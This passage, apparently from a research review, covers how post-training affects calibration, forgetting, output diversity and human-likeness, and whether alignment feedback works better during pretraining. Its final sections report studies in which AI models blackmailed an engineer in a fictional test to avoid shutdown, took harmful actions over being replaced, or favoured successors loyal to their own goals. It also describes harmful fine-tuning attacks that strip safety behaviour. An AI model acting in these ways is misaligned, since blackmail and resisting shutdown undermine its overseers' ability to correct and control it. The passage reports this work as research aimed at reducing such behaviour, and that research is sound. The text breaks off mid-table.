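The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 99% into 91%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Temperature scaling also helps distinguish lost information from hidden information. If one temperature restores calibration, the model's scores still separate doubtful answers from safe ones, and training has only stretched the scale. If the model assigns 99% confidence to both doubtful and safe answers, no temperature can separate them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the model and its calibration together, using one objective to discourage overconfidence and another to preserve task performance.

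Another option is to include calibration in the reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) outlines a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or between its confidence and 0 if the answer is wrong. Calculating the penalty requires knowing the correct answer, which is rarely possible for open-ended questions.

The proposed penalty also rewards overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of p gives an average penalty of 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty. Squaring the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) fixes the problem, because the average penalty is then lowest at p = 0.7.

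### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why some kinds of training cause more forgetting than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six benchmarks unrelated to the training task, covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics and chemistry, their example answers came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

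The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method. Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

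#### Distance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task have moved from those of the starting model. They measure this with a KL divergence that averages over the starting model's answers:

forward KL = the average, over answers y that the starting model writes, of log π_start(y|x) − log π(y|x)

The penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's answers instead, so it penalizes omissions lightly. If a policy drops half of the starting model's answers, the penalty is only 0.7 nats, but the forward KL is infinite.

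To test the idea under controlled conditions, the researchers used a small network that had learned to label pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then trained it only on the digits and accepted any answer of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Finally, they measured how much worse the network had become at labeling clothing.

Suppose any even digit is a correct answer, and the network starts by giving each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. The closest policy that is always right gives each even digit 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that label every even digit "0" produces a policy that puts all the probability on "0". Both policies are always right, but by KL divergence, the measure used in RLHF, the first is 0.22 nats from the starting network and the second is 1.83.

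A quadratic curve in the forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods (R² = 0.96). Measures of how much the network's weights or internal activity had changed had an R² of at most 0.58. For the language models, the quadratic fit was weaker (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates, but other causes could also contribute.

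The most convincing evidence that the training method itself doesn't determine how much a network forgets came from changing the examples. For each picture, the researchers calculated the fully correct set of labels closest to the network's existing predictions, then used these labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning.

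#### Why on-policy training stays close

Reinforcement learning trains on answers generated by the current model (on-policy training), and it also lowers the probability of wrong answers. Either could explain why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the two explanations.

| Method | Whose answers? | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
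|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (standard reinforcement learning) | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| Reinforcement on correct answers only | The model's own | No | Low |
| SimPO (training on preference pairs) | Other models' | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models' | No | High |

The source of the answers made the difference. In theory, discarding a model's wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their existing proportions produces the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always answer correctly. Its KL divergence from the starting model, the measure used in RLHF, is −log p nats, where p is the starting model's success rate. Repeating this step leads to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

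The experiments also offer some evidence about whether abilities are lost or just hidden. The researchers compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a score that is 1 if the same paragraphs remain neighbours. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while equally accurate ones trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the format of the answers. But a reorganised representation could still contain the same knowledge, so the lower score does not directly measure loss.

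#### Does this apply to human preferences?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested only rewards of 0 or 1. Such a reward stops pushing the language model to change once every answer is correct, and going from 50% to 100% correct takes a KL divergence of as little as 0.7 nats from the starting model. A reward model's score may keep pushing the language model to change, because some other answer can nearly always score higher.

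InstructGPT shows that on-policy training is not enough to prevent forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its SQuADv2 score by 4 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by another 14, even though that stage used the policy's own answers and a KL penalty. Lin and colleagues also trained their model on its own best answers, and it got worse at reading and translation as the reward rose. In both cases the policy may have moved far from its starting point, which would fit the idea that distance determines forgetting. It is harder to explain why increasing β, the weight of the KL penalty, a hundredfold did not restore InstructGPT's reading scores, although part of that damage came from supervised fine-tuning, before the penalty applied.

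The result for SimPO is the most relevant to preference training because SimPO is closely related to DPO. It suggests that using DPO on answers from other models is likely to cause the same kind of forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A larger model may not help. In supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models started out better but showed the same trade-off.

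### Choosing which preference labels to use

If distance causes forgetting, a developer could leave out the labels that move the model furthest for the least benefit. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) score each pair of answers on three features before training with DPO: how much more probable per token one answer is than the other under the original model, how much the answers differ in length, and how closely the vocabulary resembles that of general tests of knowledge and skill.

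To test the features separately, they divided Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into fifths and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each. When the data was ranked by the first feature, training on the lowest-risk fifth reduced general ability by 0.08 points, and training on the riskiest fifth reduced it by 3.48. The model also learned less about people's preferences from the riskiest fifth. Length had a weaker effect, with losses from 0.38 to 2.19 points. Similar vocabulary mainly made the labels less effective and did not consistently increase forgetting.

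The researchers then combined the features and kept the best 5% of the data. The table shows the results for Llama on the harmlessness labels. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, and agreement is how often the model gives a higher probability to the preferred answer in a new pair.

| Training data | Change in general ability | Change in agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −5.42 | +8.67 |
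| A random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 |
| The selected 5% | −0.93 | +10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since a random 5% did nearly as well on general ability. The selection mainly helped the model learn more from the same number of pairs. It takes little compute, at most one pass of the data through the original model, but Kim and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model. Agreement with labels is also a limited measure of success because it doesn't test the answers the model writes.

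Leaving out risky pairs has a less obvious drawback when the goal is for feedback to override pretraining. A pair counts as risky if the original model strongly favours the rejected answer, because reversing that preference takes a large change. The labels on these pairs also contradict the model's existing tendencies most directly, so leaving them out may preserve general ability partly by leaving unwanted habits unchanged.

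### Steering updates away from old abilities

Another approach keeps the labels but changes how training uses them. Each training step moves the parameters along the gradient, a direction that improves the new objective. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the part of the gradient that would affect selected old abilities.

They compute gradients on a few hundred examples of general tasks, which show the directions in which those abilities are most sensitive. From each safety update g they then subtract its component along those directions:

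new g = g − U(Uᵀg)

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the general gradients. With only two parameters, if the safety update is (3, 4) and the old ability is sensitive only to the first parameter, the new update is (0, 4). For a very small step, this leaves the selected abilities unchanged, and it is the fastest way to improve safety under that condition. Real steps are larger and the sensitive directions shift during training, so the researchers recompute them regularly, every five steps for DPO.

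The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 safety examples. Higher is better on every test.

| Training | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Standard | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
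| Standard, then weight averaging | 73.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| Mixed with general data | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Projection restored nearly all of the model's ability to follow precise instructions and kept the gain in safety, but it left general knowledge slightly worse than standard training did. Weight averaging recovered about two-thirds of the lost instruction-following ability but lost over 40% of the improvement on harmful requests, though the trade-off would change with a different α. This result is less favourable than the one Lin and colleagues reported for helpfulness and harmlessness.

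Projection had a less favourable trade-off on Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction-following fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with standard training and to 57.7 with projection, but the score on a second test of harmful requests dropped from 59.4 to 45.8. The loss also depends on the model. DPO alone lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 26 points and Qwen's by only about one.

Sun and colleagues report that their method raises Qwen's average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so tests with low starting scores can affect it heavily. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, where the original model answers 3.3% of questions correctly. A fall to 0.5% on such a test could also mean that the model declines to answer more often, without having forgotten anything. The improvement in instruction-following is better evidence that the method works.

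In a comparison on supervised fine-tuning, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection mainly protects abilities that the developer has chosen examples for. The DPO-trained Qwen model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with examples of helpful answers alone, and 3.4% when examples about truthfulness were added. A model might still lose its skill with JSON, for instance, if the developer didn't think to include examples of it.

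## Does post-training make models less varied and less like people?

Most benchmarks grade one answer at a time, so they can't show whether a model would say much the same thing to everyone who asks. Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, which researchers call mode collapse (the mode is the most probable answer). In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of five requests for a joke about coffee. The model replies each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

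### How a slight preference crowds out other answers

Suppose a reference model produces five coffee jokes, each 20% of the time. Raters like all five, but one scores 0.1 points higher than the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose it over any of the others 52.5% of the time. The table applies the formula for the optimum.

| β | Probability of the favourite joke | Chance that two users get the same joke |
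|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 95% |

At a β of 0.02, the optimal policy produces one joke almost every time, even though 47.5% of raters would pick the other joke when comparing the two. Answers with equal scores keep their original proportions, so mode collapse at the optimum requires some difference in score. That difference can be tiny, and it can come from an error in the reward model or from a habit of the raters that has little to do with quality.

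### Measuring variety after each stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF with a β of 0.05. To measure variety, they generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and calculated how many different word sequences the summaries contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often they contradicted each other.

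RLHF summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than those from supervised fine-tuning, though the rate of contradictions hardly differed. Across summaries of different posts, RLHF reduced variety only a little. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but was at least as varied across posts as supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the reward model alone does not explain the loss.

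In return, RLHF gave better answers. GPT-4, as judge, judged its summaries better than those from supervised fine-tuning, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. In a separate test of instruction-following, RLHF's advantage was greatest on requests with several steps, which differed most from the training prompts. But summary quality fell by about the same amount for every method when the test moved from Reddit to news.

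Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work badly on long answers. Their main result on diversity therefore comes from summarization, where variety has limited value.

Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, didn't help either. It made the summaries worse and less varied, although under the formula it should keep the policy closer to the supervised fine-tuned model and its variety. This can't hold at every value of β, because an overwhelming penalty would leave the policy identical to that model. Still, a developer can't count on a moderately stronger penalty to restore variety.

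### Raters favour familiar wording

Zhang and colleagues propose that part of the problem lies in the labels. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do this too, a familiar answer will beat an equally good but unusual one. The researchers call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

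r(x,y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref is the base model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to a power above one makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If the base model tells one joke 40% of the time and four others 15% each, a γ of 2 raises the first joke's share to 64%.

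Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the answer with the higher average log-probability per token more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality between the two answers went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

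However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Some are clumsy or incomplete, and a base model may also assign those a low probability. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

The estimate of α also has to be converted before it is used in the formula. The researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.03 in the formula. The probability of the first joke in the example above would then rise from 40% to 47% at β = 0.1, and to 73% at β = 0.02. So typicality bias can noticeably narrow a model's answers, but in this example it is not strong enough to make the model tell the same joke every time.

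### Asking for several answers at once

If a model's most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, a different prompt may produce more variety. *Verbalized Sampling* uses a prompt that asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. The method needs no further training and works through an ordinary chat interface.

The table gives the average diversity across a range of commercial and open models. A score of 0 means all answers have the same meaning, and higher scores mean more variety.

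| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full prompt made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as single requests. Asking for a list accounted for most of the gain, from about 60% on stories to almost 90% on jokes. People who compared pairs of answers also rated those from the full prompt as the most varied, although for jokes they scored only slightly higher than those from the plain list (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale). Larger models gained more from the full prompt, while smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers with it.

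*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, the original prompt did about as well as a request for all possible answers, or worse. When Llama 8B gave up to 100 answers, the original prompt reached 89.3% coverage and the simpler request reached 92.4%. A user who wants variety should probably start by asking for a list.

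The method is more informative about how much variety survives post-training. Tülu 3 70B, an open model with a released copy from each training stage, had a diversity score of 22.5 as a base model. After DPO, its score was only 5.3 with single requests but still about 15 with the prompt with probabilities. So about two-thirds of the base model's variety was still available, much as the old behaviours described earlier survived without appearing under ordinary prompts.

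Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as favouring good but rare answers when choosing preference pairs, or rewarding novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Fine-tuning can miss in either direction

Supervised fine-tuning, like preference training, affects variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which some model families lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. The paper's own results show that supervised fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied.

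They measure this as the chance that two independent model answers to the same prompt match, divided by the same chance for people. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. Suppose a model answers yes to a survey question 70% of the time and no 30%, so two of its answers match 58% of the time. If people split evenly, their answers match 50% of the time and the ratio is 1.16. If 90% of people say yes, their answers match 82% of the time and the ratio is 0.71.

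A model that has learned from too few examples can err in either direction, and small networks trained on artificial languages erred in both. But Skobelev and colleagues prove that the error must shrink as the model learns the target better. The difference between the two matching chances is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the target answers to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the chances differ by at most 10 percentage points.

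The researchers then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. The starting ratios on solutions to programming problems ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough human examples, ratios both above and below 1 moved towards it, and all four models came close to 1 on the surveys.

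### Learning from a model's preferences

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce only the variety in its examples. If another model wrote those examples, even a perfect imitation will be as narrow as that model. Preference labels can also make its output less varied.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had a larger model, the teacher, write summaries of news articles. They then automatically labelled every teacher summary as better than the original human-written one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-5-nano preferred the 8B model's news summaries to the human ones.

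| Training | Win rate on news | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| The same, then DPO on human labels for Reddit summaries | 58.1% | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the teacher's news summaries | 78.5% | 0.07–0.08 |

Teacher-made labels gave the highest win rate and removed most of the remaining variety. Much of the improvement came from training on news; teacher-made labels for Reddit posts raised the win rate only to 62.9%. The number of labels mattered little, since the win rate was still 77.1% with a tenth of the teacher's data.

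The loss of variety was visible in the text. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and continued in the same pattern. This template appeared in about 10% of the trained model's summaries, close to the teacher's 10.5%, but in only about 0.2% of summaries by people or by models trained on the Reddit data. Each summary read well on its own, so a judge that saw one at a time had no reason to mark it down.

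Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the same teacher-made labels kept about three times as much diversity (0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with a related method). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that on-policy training and the KL penalty keep the model from copying the teacher's template so closely.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. This requires a model to reproduce people's typical choices and mistakes as well as the variety in their answers.

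Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They gave each model a transcript up to the point where the participant responded and penalised it, as in pretraining, according to the probability it gave to the actual response. A higher probability means a lower penalty and a closer match to human behaviour.

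In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A good model of people has to assign some probability to that mistake, whereas a good assistant should answer that "seaplane" is a word.

The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The base models' average advantage (Cohen's d) was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 over models extended to process images. All three are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

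The gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened over four generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people. All of these models come from one developer, and other companies' models may have changed differently.

#### More than predictability

Post-trained models could do worse simply because they give their top response too high a probability. Suppose people press the correct key 90% of the time. A model that gives the correct key a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33, while one that gives it 99% has a penalty of 0.47. Both models rate the same key as most likely, and that key matches what people press 90% of the time.

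In experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models picked the participant's response less often than base models did. Overconfidence alone would not cause this, so post-training had also changed which response the models rated most likely.

The gaps were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People often reason with shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. The researchers suggest that base models learn these shortcuts from human text and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

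#### Which part of post-training is responsible?

The study compares finished models, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from RLHF. Instruction-tuned models have usually had supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training on images, which has little to do with raters' preferences, was also associated with a poorer match to people. Testing a copy of the model from each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, would help separate the causes.

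Further training can also make a model more like people. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier and smaller version of the collection, predicted people better than it did before fine-tuning, with an average effect size of 0.28 on tasks absent from its training. That gain is two to four times as large as the average losses from the other kinds of post-training. In survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, training on human answers also moved models towards human behaviour. What a model is trained to do evidently matters more than whether the training happens during or after pretraining.

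Prompts are a weaker remedy. Binz and colleagues put details such as a participant's age, nationality and education before the transcript, which changed the match by at most 0.02 in either direction. A prompt can still help a model match the spread of behavior across a group. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several replies with probabilities brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. Prompted this way, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the real conversations. Matching the spread doesn't show that a model can predict which people will donate.

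### When less variety is a gain

Many of the answers that post-training removes are unwanted. A model should give the same result every time it multiplies 347 by 28, and the same dose every time a pharmacist asks the same question. In the summarisation experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the models trained on teacher-made labels contradicted themselves less from one summary to the next, which is desirable in news. Most of the Llama models trained with the same method also gave safe answers to over 95% of harmful requests about violence, compared with 33% for the base model.

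Human-like behaviour can be just as unwelcome. A model helping a pupil with algebra needs to avoid the usual mistakes, but it needs to make them when a researcher uses it to simulate pupils and try out a lesson.

The loss is more serious when a task has many good answers, or when someone will compare or combine many of them. Best-of-n, for instance, gains nothing from 16 copies of the same answer. Variety also matters when a model writes training material for other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on them using another model's solutions. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered its average score on three mathematics tests from 27.2% to 26.1%, while training on problems requested five at a time, each with a probability, raised it to 32.7%.

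## Does feedback work better when it starts during pretraining?

Post-training corrects a model that has already learned to imitate internet text. A developer can instead change what the base model learns by marking, rewriting or removing unwanted text, or by adding text that describes good behaviour. This usually produces a better-behaved base model, but the advantage does not always last through later training.

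### Marking text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer, used as the reward model, graded every sentence or line of code in the training text. The scorer for offensive language was a classifier trained on online comments. For privacy, a program counted personal details such as names and phone numbers, and for code, another program counted breaches of Python's style guide. Nobody labelled text for the study, so the feedback is human only in that people had decided what the scorers should penalise.

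The most successful method was conditional training. It puts a marker meaning "good" before each segment that scores above a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" before the rest. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual. It still learns from the bad text, but learns to associate that text with the bad marker. When the model is used, its prompt starts with the good marker.

The scorer's mistakes limit how well this can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of sentences are offensive, and that the scorer marks 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones as bad. About 0.2% of the sentences marked good are offensive, and a model that imitates them perfectly will write offensive sentences at that rate.

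Korbak and colleagues measured a drop of about this size. The classifier's average toxicity score for text the models generated fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability the most on the privacy and code tasks. Weighting each segment by exp(r/β), the factor in the formula for the optimum, improved behaviour only slightly and reduced ability.

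Models given conditional training were slightly better than models given ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and did about as well on language tests after fine-tuning. They were worse at writing working programs, and their text was a little less varied.

### Feedback throughout, or only at the end?

To test whether starting early helps, the researchers took models trained without feedback on 50% or 90% of the text and trained them with feedback on the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. On the privacy task, these models produced 1.8 and 2.3 personal details per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.3 for the model trained with feedback throughout.

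Starting feedback early also made models more resistant to hostile prompts. Another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal details, improving them over ten rounds. The model trained with feedback throughout took all ten rounds to do as badly as a model whose feedback started late did after one. The attacks became more effective with each round under every training method.

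However, the models that started early also received two or ten times as much feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that good behaviour is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. A test of timing alone would give two models the same number of scored tokens, one model early and the other late. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as the late method, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't compare early feedback with well-tuned RLHF.

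### Rewriting the web

Later projects applied the idea to larger models. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote harmful pages as 100 billion tokens of safer text. For example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The most harmful passages also became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

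The share of attacks that succeeded on safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard ability tests did not fall, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before that point, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the additions started at 20% or 60%. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. General ability hardly depended on the timing, with average scores of 37.2% for starting at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%.

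Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, left the text as it was and inserted a short safety judgement roughly every 100 words. To make these judgements, a small classifier labelled each passage either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. They ended a document after an unsafe passage, so the model learned to stop there. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in supervised fine-tuning.

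A second model learned to make the judgements only during fine-tuning. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the model trained to make them since pretraining. The behaviour persisted in both models after further fine-tuning on mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful answers instead, it soon disappeared from the second model but lasted longer in the model that had learned it in both stages.

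That durability depended on the provider controlling the model. In the main tests, the provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's data and began each answer with the marker that opens a safety judgement. Without these two measures, the success rate of attacks after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. Early training would therefore do little to protect an open model from someone determined to change it.

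### Stories about well-behaved AI

Internet text also contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or turn on people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Some models received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose well or badly. For another model, the researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of the training text.

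The models then answered two-option questions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option. The extra documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
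| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one.

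The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last billion tokens of base training. The model then chose badly 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many documents. Average ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the version.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, using either the good or the bad examples. It then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations, the good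 and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and in tests with tools, neither model differed clearly from one trained on no extra documents.

Both kinds of document sometimes improved behaviour in conversation. OpenAI suggests that training on text about the subject may itself help the model recognise failures. If so, part of the benefit comes from learning about misbehaviour rather than imitating good characters.

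### Teaching values before post-training

Anthropic has used a related method in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers believe that in a test with tools, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters in dramatic stories. The models misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the persona selection model.

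The researchers trained a base model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

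Better post-training data worked at least as well in the same project. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to roughly 1%. Poor results from post-training may therefore be due to poor examples rather than to starting late.

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preference to affordability, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took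 more pro-American positions on politics.

The researchers then trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining how a model should think about being replaced. This training, combined with fine-tuning on example conversations, cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. But one of the researchers explained in the online discussion of *model spec midtraining* that these tests started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. The results support teaching reasons before examples, but they provide little evidence about doing so before any post-training.

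### Does early training last longer?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a case in which the advantage disappeared. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions, the two versions scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The first comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

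The table compares the main tests of persistence.

| Study | Model | Early data | Later training | Advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
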